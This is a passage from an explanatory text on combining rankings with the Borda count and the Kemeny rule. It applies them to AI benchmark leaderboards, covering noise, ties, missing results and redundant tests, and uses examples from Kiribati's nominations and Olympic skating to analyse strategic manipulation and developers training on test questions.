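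Suppose a third model, Z, scores between Y and X on the two tests that Y wins and comes last on the other three. This gives the three XYZ and two YZX lists from earlier. The Kemeny rule still puts X first, but the Borda count now puts Y first, because Y is two places ahead of X on the two tests with large gaps and only one place behind on the others.

### When to ignore the gaps

Ignoring the gaps between scores makes sense when the scores have different scales. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better. Systems A, B and C score 10, 13 and 15 on one task, and no score exceeds 5 on the other five. Averaging the scores gives the order ABC, which is the order on the task with the large numbers. The Borda count and the Kemeny rule both give CBA.

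Rescaling each test's scores to run from its worst model to its best would remove this problem. But adding one very weak model would then stretch a test's range and shrink the gaps between all the other models on it, which could reverse the order of two of them in the combined ranking.

Human judges also use the same scale differently. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno (2021), in *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations*, examined a student paper competition in which judges gave both scores and rankings. One judge gave a paper 4.5 out of 10 for its contribution and another gave it 9, yet both ranked it first among the papers they had read. Another paper received 8, 8, 8, 7 and 2. The 2 lowers its average from 7.75 to 6.6, whereas in a ranking the harshest judge can only put a paper last.

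If the scores do share a scale, the case for ranking is much weaker. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno cite a 1976 proof by Ralph Keeney that averaging scores satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, since the order of two options then depends only on their own scores. If the scores for X and Y are percentages of similar jobs done correctly, a buyer would get about eight more jobs in every hundred right with Y. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno's own method looks for final scores that depart as little as possible from both the judges' rankings and the gaps between their scores.

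### Noise that becomes a full step

A lead of 0.1 points is also likely to be luck. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites differences of 1 to 3 points between runs of the same model on the same test, and of more than 5 points between versions of the testing software. If X and Y are equally good on the three close tests, X would win all three only one time in eight. Otherwise, Y would win at least three of the five tests and come first.

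Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with results for 173 models. Two models shared the lead at 79.2 percent. The researchers repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random from the 500 and ranked the models again. The two leaders came first in only 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the draws, and the third-place model came first in 26.4 percent. Each leader's plausible ranks ran from 1 to 6, and the test could not reliably separate the leading group of 13 models. Draws of 268 tasks give noisier results than a full rerun would, so these ranges may be somewhat too wide.

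If a model falls from first to sixth on one test by chance, it loses five Borda points, which sets it back against every other model in the table. Under the Kemeny rule, the fall changes only its pairwise tallies against the five models that passed it.

Some tests barely separate the models. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and found almost no significant differences between the models in virology. A Borda count over the subjects would still give the top model in virology 14 points and the bottom one none. One nearly random list does little harm among 57, but it would supply a twelfth of the points if there were only 12 lists.

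Neuhof and Benjamini suggest an indifference margin, such as two percentage points, below which a difference counts as a tie. The result may no longer be a ranking. If A scores 70, B 68.5 and C 67, then A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. The Borda count and the Kemeny rule can still use this result, because they need only the pairwise tallies, and a tie can add half a vote to each side. The margin also creates a new cutoff, where a gap of 1.9 points is a tie and a gap of 2.1 is a full win.

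### Ties

Under the Borda count, tied options usually share the points for the places they occupy. If a list ties A and B above C, A and B get 1.5 points each, which keeps the list's total at 3. If each tied option got the lower number of points instead, lists with ties would have fewer points in total than lists without them. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B*, a 2026 comparison of language models, does the equivalent with average ranks by giving tied models the midpoint of the places they share.

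The Kemeny rule needs a distance that allows ties. Kemeny and the mathematician Laurie Snell counted half a reversal for a pair tied in one ranking but not the other. Suppose a lists place A above B, b lists place B above A, and t lists tie them. The pair adds b + t/2 to the total distance if the combined ranking places A above B, a + t/2 if it places B above A, and (a + b)/2 if it ties them. If the combined ranking must be strict, the tied lists have no influence on this pair's order, because they add t/2 either way. If it may contain ties, then for this pair alone a tie gives the smallest distance whenever a and b differ by less than t. With four lists for A, three for B and three ties, placing A above B gives a distance of 4.5 and a tie gives 3.5.

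Nigam, Springael and Sörensen (2026), in *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings*, describe a general version that replaces the penalty of half a reversal with a penalty p for each pair tied in only one of the two rankings. It is a true distance only if p is between 1/2 and 1. The lower limit is needed because the penalties for going from AB to a tie and then to BA add up to 2p, which must not be less than the direct distance of 1. Nigam and colleagues use p = 1. In the example with ten lists, this gives a total penalty of 6 for placing A first and 7 for a tie, so the higher value of p changes the result from a tie to a win for A.

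Kendall's original correlation has a related problem, because it divides by zero when a judge ties everything. *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* explains that Emond and Mason avoided this by scoring a tie as a win for both options. Their correlation, which corresponds exactly to Kemeny and Snell's distance, is 0 between a list that ties everything and any strict ranking.

### Missing results

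Complete rankings are rare in practice. In Dublin North in 1992, only 8.3 percent of the 43,941 voters ranked all 12 candidates, and half of all voters ranked four or fewer. Tables of AI results have even more gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found scores for only 7.6 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs. After they dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest results, the table was still 23.3 percent full.

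Narodytska and Walsh (2014), in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*, set out three ways to adapt the Borda count.

- Rounding up: named options get their usual points and the others get none.
- Averaging: named options get their usual points and the others share the points for the remaining places equally.
- Rounding down: the last named option gets 1 point, the one above it 2, and so on, so a short list carries less weight. The Irish Green Party elects its chair this way.

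The choice of scoring rule can decide the winner. Suppose seven lists name only A, four name only B, and five rank all three options in the order C, B, A. The last row uses the Dowdall scale from Nauru, which gives 1 point to a list's first option, 1/2 to its second, 1/3 to its third, and nothing to unnamed options.

| Convention | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding up | 14 | 13 | 10 | A |
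| Averaging | 16 | 16.5 | 15.5 | B |
| Rounding down | 7 | 9 | 10 | C |
| Dowdall scale | 8.67 | 6.5 | 5 | A |

The Kemeny rule also needs a convention for options that a list doesn't name. If they are treated as tied for last place, B beats A by 9 to 7, A beats C by 7 to 5, and C beats B by 5 to 4, so the strict Kemeny ranking is BAC. Emond and Mason instead count a list only for pairs in which it ranks both options. The 11 lists with a single name then have no effect, and the result is CBA.

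The better convention depends on why the option is missing. A voter who stops after one name probably likes the others less, so placing them last is reasonable. A model may be missing from a test because nobody paid to run it, in which case its absence is not evidence that it is weak.

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for handling missing results. It averages each system's Borda points equally over every complete ranking that agrees with the partial list. If a test ranks X above Y and has no result for Z, the complete rankings are ZXY, XZY and XYZ. X gets 5/3 points on average, Z gets 1 and Y gets 1/3.

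If a test ranks k models, a missing model is equally likely to fall into any of the k + 1 gaps above, between and below them. The model in place i therefore ranks above the missing one with probability (k + 1 − i)/(k + 1). Adding up these probabilities shows that a missing model gets the average number of points, as if it had finished in the middle.

This can hurt a strong model. Suppose ten models take six tests, but one of them, X, misses three. X comes first on the three tests it takes, with Y second, and Y comes first on the other three. X gets 27 points for its wins and 13.5 for the tests it missed, a total of 40.5. Y gets 24 points from the tests that X took and 8.9 from each of the others, a total of 50.7. Y finishes ahead of X, although X beat Y on every test they both took.

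Under the Kemeny rule with Emond and Mason's convention, X beats every other model by 3 to 0 and comes first. But a model that took a single test and won it would also beat every rival, by 1 to 0, and come first. Himmi and colleagues give a formula for how many comparisons two models need before the difference between them is reliable. At the 90 percent level, even a model that wins every time needs at least five shared tests.

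Himmi and colleagues tested their method by randomly deleting scores from four collections of language tests and comparing the resulting rankings with those from the full data. When 5 to 40 percent of the scores were missing, their method's rank correlation with the full ranking was more than 10 points higher than that of a plain average of the remaining scores. The two methods chose different winners most of the time on three collections and about half the time on the fourth.

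These experiments measure stability and can't show that the full ranking was right. They also delete scores at random, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that real results are concentrated on popular models and popular benchmarks. If developers tend to leave out tests on which their models do badly, giving a model average points for a missing result rewards them for leaving it out.

When most results are missing, many pairs are never compared directly. In the student paper competition, 63 judges each read three to five of the 58 papers. Together they compared at most 630 of the 1,653 pairs directly, so the order of more than 60 percent of the pairs depends entirely on comparisons with other papers.

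### Repeated and related tests

If two tests always produce the same ranking, that ranking gets two votes. Suppose one of the five BCA tests in the running example also appears under two other names. A's majority over B shrinks from 3 to 1, and C's majority over A grows from 1 to 3. The Kemeny ranking changes from ABC to BCA, moving A from first to last. The Borda order stays BAC, but three extra copies of an ABC test instead would put A ahead of B by 26 points to 25.

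Real tests are rarely exact copies of each other, but some are close. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied a leaderboard that combined six tests for 4,576 models. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96. They estimated how many independent things the six tests measured, using an index that equals 1 if one pattern explains all the differences between models and 6 if six patterns explain them equally. The index was 1.7. When they weighted the tests at random, the leader changed 38 percent of the time. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a set of 12 tests, where pointing at objects got two twelfths of the weight and spatial reasoning about video got one twelfth.

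But a high correlation does not prove that a test is redundant, because two accurate, independent tests of general ability would also agree closely. The problem is shared error, as with the two judges who share a teacher. Correlations also depend on which models are in the table. Sha and Zhao found that MATH and MuSR, tests of mathematics and of reasoning about stories, correlated at about 0.5 across all the models but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188.

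Weights are the usual remedy for repeated tests. A test with weight 2 counts as two identical lists, so the Borda count doubles its points and the Kemeny rule doubles its distances. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) sets the weights automatically by comparing the tests' written descriptions. Each test's weight is 1 divided by a measure of how many tests are similar to it, including itself. Two identical tests that resemble no others each get a weight of one half.

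Lin and Lin tried this with their own method for combining scores, on 354 versions of models. When they listed existing tests again, up to four times, models moved by an average of 0.63 places with their weights, compared with 1.95 places under equal weights. But their weights made almost no difference to how well the overall order predicted results on tests left out of the calculation.

These weights fail when results are missing. If five copies of a test share one vote, a model with a result for only one of them gets a fifth of a vote for that skill, while a model with results for all five gets a full vote. Lin and Lin show that no fixed set of positive weights avoids this, so they recalculate the weights for each model from the tests it has results for.

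### Grouping tests and ranking in two stages

Organisers often group related tests by hand. Suppose a league table includes the 57 subjects of MMLU and 12 other tests. If each subject counts as a separate test, MMLU supplies 57 of the 69 lists, or 83 percent. If all the subjects gave the same order, the Kemeny rule would return that order regardless of the other 12 lists. Grouping the subjects into one test reduces MMLU's share to one list in 13.

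Grouping tests makes a ranking less reliable. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) examined HELM, a collection that at the time ranked models by mean win rate and grouped 40 smaller tests into 16 scenarios. They estimated that if HELM had chosen different tests, the top two models would have swapped places 22 percent of the time with grouping and 14 percent of the time with each small test counted separately. They also found that tests agreed no more with others in their group than with tests in other groups, which undermines the reason for grouping them. If the grouped tests do measure one skill, however, counting them separately gives a more stable ranking but answers a narrower question.

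When questions are grouped into tests, the ranking can be done in one stage or two. Colombo and colleagues describe both for the case where scores exist for each question. In one stage, each question produces a list, and a single Borda count combines them all. In two stages, a Borda count first produces one list per test, and a second count combines those lists.

Suppose X beats Y on six of ten questions in each of two tests, and on only one of ten in a third. If all 30 questions are combined in one stage, Y wins by 17 to 13. If each test is ranked first and the three rankings are then combined, X wins by two tests to one, because ranking each test discards the size of the wins, just as ranking the scores on each question discarded the gaps between them.

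Under the Kemeny rule, combining all the lists at once can give a different winner from combining them within each test first and then combining the results. This can happen even when the same option wins every test, as in the earlier example with 57 lists in three groups. It can't happen with the Borda count when the same option wins every test.

Colombo and colleagues compared one-stage ranking, two-stage ranking and the plain average on nine real collections of scores, and the three methods picked three different winners in eight of the collections. In simulations, they gave 20 systems a known order and then replaced the scores on some of the 20 tests with scores that favoured the reverse order. The two-stage ranking put three quarters of the pairs in the wrong order only after 10 or 11 tests were reversed. The one-stage ranking did so after 5 to 10, depending on how noisy the genuine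 scores were, and the average after 2 to 5. The likely reason is that the reversed scores agreed with each other more closely than the genuine ones did, which gave them extra influence when all the questions were pooled. Ranking the systems on each test first limits a bad test to one list, however consistent its errors are.

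## Deliberate manipulation

Colombo and colleagues deliberately included bad tests in their simulations, but in real rankings people may have reasons to distort the result. An evaluator can submit a false ranking. An entrant can add options, such as weaker copies that raise the original under the Borda count or clones that change which option wins a cycle under the Kemeny rule. A developer can raise one option's rank on chosen tests, for instance by training a model on the test questions.

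### False lists in the running example

B wins the running example under the Borda count, but the six ABC evaluators prefer A. They already rank A first, so they can't give it more points. They can, however, report ACB, which moves one point from B to C on each list.

| False lists | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 22 | 15 | B |
| Three ABC evaluators report ACB | 20 | 19 | 18 | A |
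| All six ABC evaluators report ACB | 20 | 16 | 21 | C |
| Three ABC report ACB, one BAC reports BCA | 19 | 19 | 19 | Three-way tie |
| Three ABC report ACB, two BAC report BCA | 18 | 19 | 20 | C |
| Three CAB evaluators report ACB | 23 | 22 | 12 | A |

Three or four false lists make A the winner. If all six evaluators lie, C wins, which is the result they like least, so they need to know roughly how the others voted and agree on who will lie. The BAC evaluators can retaliate by putting A last, but this can't put B back in first place. One such list produces a three-way tie, and two make C the winner, although C came last on the honest lists.

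The French mathematician Laplace made this objection in 1812. According to Truchon, Laplace thought that even honest voters would be tempted to rank the strongest rivals last, which would favour mediocre candidates, and that institutions had dropped the method for this reason. Borda's answer to the objection was that his method was only for honest people.

The last row of the table shows a different lie. The CAB evaluators see their last choice, B, in first place. C has little chance of winning, so three of them move A above C, and A wins.

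Under the Kemeny rule, honest rankings produce ABC, but the three BAC evaluators can get B ranked first by lying. If two of them report BCA, C's majority over A grows from 10–9 to 12–7. A's 11–8 majority over B is then the smallest in the cycle, so the rule reverses it instead of C's majority over A, and the result is BCA. One false ranking only ties BCA with ABC, and a third would not change the result.

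This difference between the methods is general. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021) observe in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* that a group that wants a particular Kemeny ranking can do no better than report that ranking. When a member replaces another list with the wanted ranking, the wanted ranking's total distance from the lists falls by the distance between the two. No other ranking's total can fall by more, because the distance between two rankings is never greater than the distance through a third. Under the Borda count, reporting the wanted ranking is not always best. If the six ABC evaluators want the result ABC, reporting ABC gives them BAC, but if three of them report ACB instead, the result is ABC.

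### No reasonable rule is immune

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that manipulation is possible under a broad class of voting rules. If a rule accepts all possible rankings and picks one winner, at least three options can win, and no single voter always decides the result, then there is some set of rankings in which one voter can get a winner they prefer by reporting a false ranking.

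A single evaluator can change the Borda winner in a variant of the running example if ties go to the alphabetically first option. If one of the six ABC evaluators sincerely held ACB instead, B would lead A by 21 points to 20. One of the remaining ABC evaluators could then report ACB, which would lower B's score to 20 and make A win the tie.

Under a later theorem, also described by Truchon, a rule is immune to manipulation only if the winner keeps winning whenever no list moves it below an option it had been above. The Borda count fails this test. A wins when three of the lists are ACB, but B wins if those three lists change to ABC, even though A is still first on each of them.

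The theorem is about single winners, but similar limits apply to rules that produce a full ranking. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Eberl and Lederer (2026) assume that voters want the result to be as close as possible to their own list in Kendall tau distance, and call a rule strategyproof if no voter can bring the result closer by submitting a false list. They show that with five or more options and an even number of voters, no strategyproof rule both treats all voters alike and respects unanimity. The same holds with four options if the number of voters is a multiple of four.

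They found the proof by turning the question into a logical formula. For five options and two voters, the formula has about 59 million clauses, and a computer showed in less than a minute that they can't all be satisfied together. The human-readable proof is more than 20 pages long, so they also checked the theorem with the proof assistant Isabelle. The result doesn't extend to every odd number of voters, because some rules meet all the conditions with four options and three or five voters. However, with four options and three or more voters, no strategyproof rule always returns the majority order when the majorities form no cycle, so the Kemeny rule, which does, isn't strategyproof.

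With three options, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof in this sense, given suitable tie-breaking. The example of the BAC evaluators is consistent with this. ABC and BCA are each one swap away from BAC, so these evaluators gained nothing by Kendall tau distance. Their lie helps them only if they care more about who comes first than about the rest of the order.

Four options are enough for a single evaluator to gain by lying, even by this measure. In Eberl and Lederer's example, five evaluators hold ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB, and the Kemeny ranking is DABC. If the BCDA evaluator reports CBDA, three rankings tie, including CDAB. If the tie-break selects CDAB, the result's distance from the evaluator's true ranking falls from 4 to 3. Yet B, this evaluator's favourite, drops from third place to last, which suggests that Kendall tau distance is a poor guide to what evaluators want from a lie.

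### Gains that cost something

A weaker requirement does distinguish the two methods. In *Strategy-proof preference aggregation*, Bossert and Sprumont (2014) require only that a false list never produce a ranking that lies between the honest result and the evaluator's true list. A ranking lies between the two if it keeps every pair on which they agree and moves closer to the evaluator's list on some others, so the evaluator gains on some pairs and loses on none.

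Eberl and Lederer note that the Kemeny rule always meets this requirement. Let X be the honest result, V the evaluator's true list and Y a ranking between them. V is closer to Y than to X by the full distance between X and Y. By the triangle inequality, no other list can be closer to Y by a larger margin, so a lie can't help Y overtake X. The same argument works for a group of evaluators who share a list. Any gain from lying under the Kemeny rule therefore always involves a loss elsewhere, as when the BAC evaluators got B above A but lost A above C.

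Under the Borda count, by contrast, three ABC evaluators change the result from BAC to ABC, their own list, by lying, and give up nothing. The CAB evaluators also gain by lying, because the honest result, BAC, is the exact reverse of their list, and their lie produces ABC, which at least has A above B. Under the Kemeny rule, evaluators whose list is the reverse of the honest result could gain nothing by lying, because every ranking lies between a list and its reverse.

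An evaluator can still gain a lot by lying under the Kemeny rule when there are many options. With ten options there are 45 pairs, and Eberl and Lederer construct a profile in which the honest result agrees with one evaluator on 1 pair and a slightly false list raises this to 35. For positional rules, including the Borda count, the ratio of agreement after lying to agreement when honest is unbounded. Since no result can agree on more than 45 pairs, lying must sometimes help an evaluator who would otherwise agree with the result on no pairs, as it did the CAB evaluators.

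### Which method is easier to manipulate

Worst cases don't show how often lies succeed. Truchon summarises a 1990 study by Saari that compared positional rules, assuming that all profiles are equally likely. A small group, of fewer than about five people, has the lowest or nearly the lowest chance of success under the Borda count. But with three options, manipulation can have the largest expected effect under the Borda count, because a large, well-coordinated group can change the result a lot.

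The Borda count's equal steps between ranks limit how much a small group can change the result by lying. Suppose three options score 1, s and 0 points. An evaluator who ranks them ABC and wants A to beat B can move B from second to last, which takes s points from B. A CAB evaluator with the same aim can move A from second to first, which gives A another 1 − s points. When s is 1/2, as in the Borda count, each lie changes the gap between A and B by half a point. At any other value of s, one of the two lies changes it by more.

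The Borda count does worse in comparisons with other kinds of rules. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, simulated elections under eight rules and measured how often a group of voters could gain by voting insincerely together. Instant runoff was the least vulnerable rule, and the Borda count was among the most vulnerable. *Towards less manipulable voting systems* reports the same for coalitions, using both simulations and elections from real experiments. Saari's finding doesn't conflict with these results, because it concerns small groups and compares the Borda count only with other positional rules.

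The evidence on manipulating the Kemeny rule is mostly theoretical. Truchon points out that a false list can only shift a pair's tally in the direction the evaluator dislikes. If the majorities form no cycle, evaluators who lie therefore have to create one to gain. In his example, a single evaluator creates a cycle and gets B into first place by reporting BCEDAF instead of BACEDF. When more than half of the lists are identical, no minority can change the result.

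The Borda count can give a majority a reason to lie when its first choice would otherwise lose. If three evaluators rank the options XYZ and two rank them YZX, Y wins when everyone reports honestly. But if two of the three XYZ evaluators report XZY, X wins with 6 points to Y's 5 and Z's 4. X is the Condorcet winner, so it is hard to say that the lie made the result worse.

Truchon also thought that the Kemeny rule's heavy computation would deter manipulators, but he considered the overall comparison an open question. In the running example, changing the winner takes two false lists under the Kemeny rule and three under the Borda count, but one profile doesn't settle the question.

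A false list may be impossible to recognise, because a judge who sincerely overrates a compatriot can hand in the same list as one who lies to help a compatriot. Truchon cites a 1996 study by Campbell and Galbraith, who found a small national bias among judges in 24 Olympic skating competitions, stronger for medal contenders. The International Skating Union responded by counting only some of the judges, drawn at random, for example 9 out of a panel of 12 to 14, and keeping the scores anonymous. Truchon expected this to make lies less likely to succeed, but he warned that anonymity might also encourage extravagant scores.

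### Kiribati's presidential nominations

Kiribati, a Pacific island state, provides a real example of what organised groups can do under a Borda count. *Social Choice in the South Seas* (Reilly, 2002) describes how parliament chooses the short list from which the public elects the president. Each member of parliament ranks four candidates, giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the four with the highest totals go on the ballot. In 1991 eight candidates from four groups competed for the four places.

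| Candidate | Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teannaki | Government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke | Government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Tito | Opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
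| Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

Drawing on a study by Howard Van Trease, Reilly reports that the government and the Waaki ae Boou group had agreed to swap votes to get both their leaders, Teannaki and Teiwaki, nominated and to keep out Tito and Tentoa, two of the most popular politicians in the country. Boanareke and Tinga received no first places, but together they took 25 of the 41 second places and 26 of the 41 third places. After the nomination they went home and did not campaign, and their combined share of the public vote was less than 10 percent. Teannaki became president.

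The two dummy candidates made the scheme work, so this case combines false lists with strategic entry. Without the dummies, the allies would have had to give their second and third places to real rivals or to each other's leaders. Judging from the totals, the other two groups seem to have tried something similar, with Tito's ten supporters apparently putting Bamatang second, Teitiniman third and Tentoa fourth. But those two groups had only 13 first places combined, while the allies had 28.

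The Borda count was only partly responsible for the result. The allies were a majority, and the procedure allowed one majority to fill all four places. Tinga appeared on 28 of the 41 ballots, Boanareke on 27 and Tito on only 15, so a method based on majorities would probably have nominated the same four candidates. Counting only first places would have nominated the four group leaders instead.

Reilly found no evidence of comparable tactics in Nauru's parliamentary elections, which use the 1, 1/2, 1/3 scale. He adds that there was also little evidence of their absence. Voters in a general election would find it much harder to learn each other's intentions and coordinate than 41 members of parliament who meet regularly.

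### When the best lie is hard to find

Manipulation is a smaller threat if evaluators can't work out which false ranking to submit. Under the Borda count, a single evaluator can do this easily by ranking the favourite first and the others in reverse order of their scores on the other evaluators' lists. A group has a harder task because it must spread points over the rivals so that none passes the favourite. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra recount that the difficulty of this problem was unknown for a long time. Researchers proved it NP-complete only after they found a suitable problem in the scheduling literature.

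Under the Kemeny rule, evaluators who want a particular ranking know what to report, but finding out whether it will work is as hard as checking that a ranking is a Kemeny ranking. If they only want one option to win, they can still all report the same list, but they have to find the right one. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra conjecture that this problem would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly, but they proved this only for a variant of Slater's rule. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (De Haan, 2016) proved it for judgment aggregation, where people vote on logically connected statements instead of ranking options. That doesn't settle the question for rankings, which are a special case of judgment aggregation and could be easier.

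Jain and Thakur (2026), in *Bribery's Influence on Ranked Aggregation*, consider an outsider who can pay to have lists rewritten, each at its own price. If the outsider only wants the total distance between a target ranking and the lists to fall below some limit, a computer can quickly find the cheapest plan. Every bribed list should be changed to match the target, so the outsider only has to choose the lists that reduce the distance most for the money.

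However, a small total distance does not make the target the Kemeny ranking, because another ranking may be closer. Jain and Thakur illustrate this with deleted lists. Suppose there are three ABC lists, two ACB and one CBA, and an organiser who may drop one list wants the result ACB. Dropping CBA, the list that disagrees most with the target, cuts the target's total distance from 5 to 3, but the Kemeny ranking is still ABC. Dropping one ABC list only cuts the distance to 4, but it makes ACB the Kemeny ranking because C now beats B by 3 to 2. Deciding whether bribery can make a target the Kemeny ranking is hard in general, and Jain and Thakur list the corresponding question for a single winner as open.

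These results give little protection to a typical league table, because with a dozen options a computer can try one false list after another. A manipulator's main difficulty is learning what the other lists will be, and in a published table of test results everyone can see them.

### Training on the test

A developer who trains a model on a test's questions raises that model's rank on that test and leaves the other models in the same order. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer, Kreuter and Jansen) shows that choosing which tests to train on is the same problem as "shift bribery", in which someone pays voters to move one candidate up their lists. Finding the smallest set of tests that puts a model first is NP-hard under the Borda count, and therefore under mean win rate. Even so, the researchers solved it exactly for thousands of models, and all their calculations took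 about two hours on a laptop.

In the running example, suppose a developer wants C to win and can move it to the top of any list. Under the Borda count, changing three ABC tests is enough, giving C 21 points, B 19 and A 17. Under the Kemeny rule, the developer must change four tests. Making C the Condorcet winner takes five.

On real tests, the order of difficulty was reversed for the typical model. The researchers used 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, and 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. For each model, they calculated how many tests its developer would have to train on for it to rank first. The table gives the medians for all models and for the quarter with the highest average scores.

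| Models | Average score | Pairwise majority | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 tasks, all 4,507 models | 13 | 12 | 22 |
| 24 tasks, strongest quarter | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 57 subjects, all 22 models | 16 | 29 | 44.5 |
| 57 subjects, strongest 6 models | 6.5 | 18 | 21 |

A weak model can easily raise its average score by gaining a great deal on a few tests. Under pairwise majority, a model that comes first on more than half of the tests beats every other model, however badly it does on the rest. The study also accepts a tie, so a typical model never needs to train on more than 12 of the 24 tasks or 29 of the 57 subjects. Mean win rate has no such limit, because a model far down the table ranks thousands of places below the leaders on every task it hasn't trained on. With 4,507 models, Borda's formula guarantees a win only if a model comes first on all 24 tasks.

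The study did not test the Kemeny rule, but the same upper limit applies because the rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first. First place on 13 of the 24 tasks, or 29 of the 57 subjects, is therefore always enough to win.

Mean win rate loses much of its advantage near the top of the table, where developers have the most to gain. On the 57 subjects, its lead over pairwise majority shrinks from 15.5 subjects to 3 for the six strongest models. On the 24 tasks, 0.49 percent of models could reach the top by training on at most five tasks under mean win rate, compared with 0.33 percent under pairwise majority and 0.98 percent under the average score. Pairwise majority was therefore slightly harder for the closest contenders to rig on these tasks, as in the running example.

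The calculations favour the developer because they assume that training on a test always produces a perfect score and never makes the model worse on other tests, and that the rival models stay the same. In practice, leaked questions may help only partly and may harm performance elsewhere, so a real developer would probably need to train on more tests than the table suggests. The assumption of perfect scores affects the average most, because a model that had 20 percent of the answers right gains 80 points on that test.

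If a table uses mean win rate, entering weaker copies of a model may also take a developer less work than training on 22 tasks. In 2025 the organisers of HELM switched from mean win rate to the average score for a new collection called HELM Capabilities, because mean win rate depends on which models are in the table and is sensitive to small differences in scores. Entering copies can't change a model's average score, but in these experiments a typical developer needed far fewer tests to rig the average than to rig mean win rate.

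## What happened when real rankings were combined

Invented profiles show that the Borda count and the Kemeny rule can fail, but not how often either fails on real rankings or whether the failures change the winner. Judged sport, comparisons of learning algorithms and leaderboards of AI models provide some evidence on both questions.

### Thirty Olympic skating competitions

For decades, skating judges' marks were used only to rank the skaters on each judge's list, and officials then combined the lists. Truchon took the lists from the short and free programmes of the men's, women's and pairs events at the 1976, 1988, 1992, 1994 and 2002 Olympics, 30 competitions in all. He combined them using the Borda count, the Kemeny rule and two rules of the International Skating Union. The older Union rule, in force until 1998, gave a skater the best place that a majority of the judges thought she had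 reached. If two of nine judges ranked her first and three ranked her second, her place was second. Its successor counted the rivals each skater beat or tied by majority, much as Llull's method did, and broke ties with the Borda count.

Truchon found 19 majority cycles across 12 of the 30 competitions, although judges who all follow the same instructions should rarely produce one. He cites a survey by Gehrlein that puts the chance of a cycle among three options and nine voters between 5.6 and 17 percent, under assumptions that favour cycles. The result is less surprising given that a field of 27 skaters contains 2,925 groups of three, any of which could form a cycle.

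Most of the 19 cycles also depend on ties. A judge could place two skaters level, so nine judges could split evenly. Truchon counted a cycle if each skater beat or tied the next, and by his table only seven of the cycles consist entirely of strict majorities. The longest cycle has nine skaters, in places 12 to 20 of the women's short programme in 1988, and it includes ties. The longest strict cycle has six skaters, in places 6 to 11 of the women's short programme in 2002. None of the seven strict cycles included a skater in the top four places, but one of the others included a skater whom the older rule had put third.

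In 28 of the competitions, one skater beat each of the others by majority and so was the clear Kemeny winner. In the other two, the women's free programmes of 1992 and 1994, two skaters tied for that position.

Truchon also compared the methods two at a time, counting the pairs of skaters they put in opposite order, with half a point for each pair that only one method tied. Adding up his figures over the 30 competitions gives these totals.

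| Methods compared | Pairs in a different order | Average per competition |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny and the 1998 rule | 30 | 1.0 |
| Borda and the 1998 rule | 46.5 | 1.6 |
| Older rule and the 1998 rule | 49.5 | 1.7 |
| Kemeny and the older rule | 65.5 | 2.2 |
| Borda and the older rule | 66 | 2.2 |
| Borda and Kemeny | 73.5 | 2.5 |

Borda and Kemeny differed the most among the four methods and never agreed completely. The gap ranged from half a pair in four of the pair-skating events to 6 pairs in the women's short programme of 1988, the one with the nine-skater cycle. These gaps are small relative to the number of pairs. The women's events of 2002 had 27 skaters and therefore 351 pairs, and the two methods differed on 2 pairs in the short programme and 2.5 in the free. The Kemeny rule looks especially close to the 1998 rule partly because, where several Kemeny rankings tied and had no usable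 average, Truchon chose the one nearest to the order by number of majorities won.

Even such small differences can decide a medal. In 2002 officials added each skater's place in the short programme to twice her place in the free programme. The skater Truchon labels D came fourth and then first, for a total of 4 + 2 = 6. Skater B came second in both, for a total of 2 + 4 = 6. D finished first overall, so the tie must have gone to the winner of the free programme.

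Truchon combined the two programmes only under the official rules, but the places he reports are enough to combine them under the other rules. The Kemeny rule gives B and D the same places as the 1998 rule, so they tie again. The Borda count puts D fifth in the short programme and ties her with B for first in the free programme. B then has 2 + 2 = 4 and D has 5 + 2 = 7, so B wins the event. D's drop from fourth to fifth in the short programme would have been enough for B to win, because it gives D a total of 7 against B's 6.

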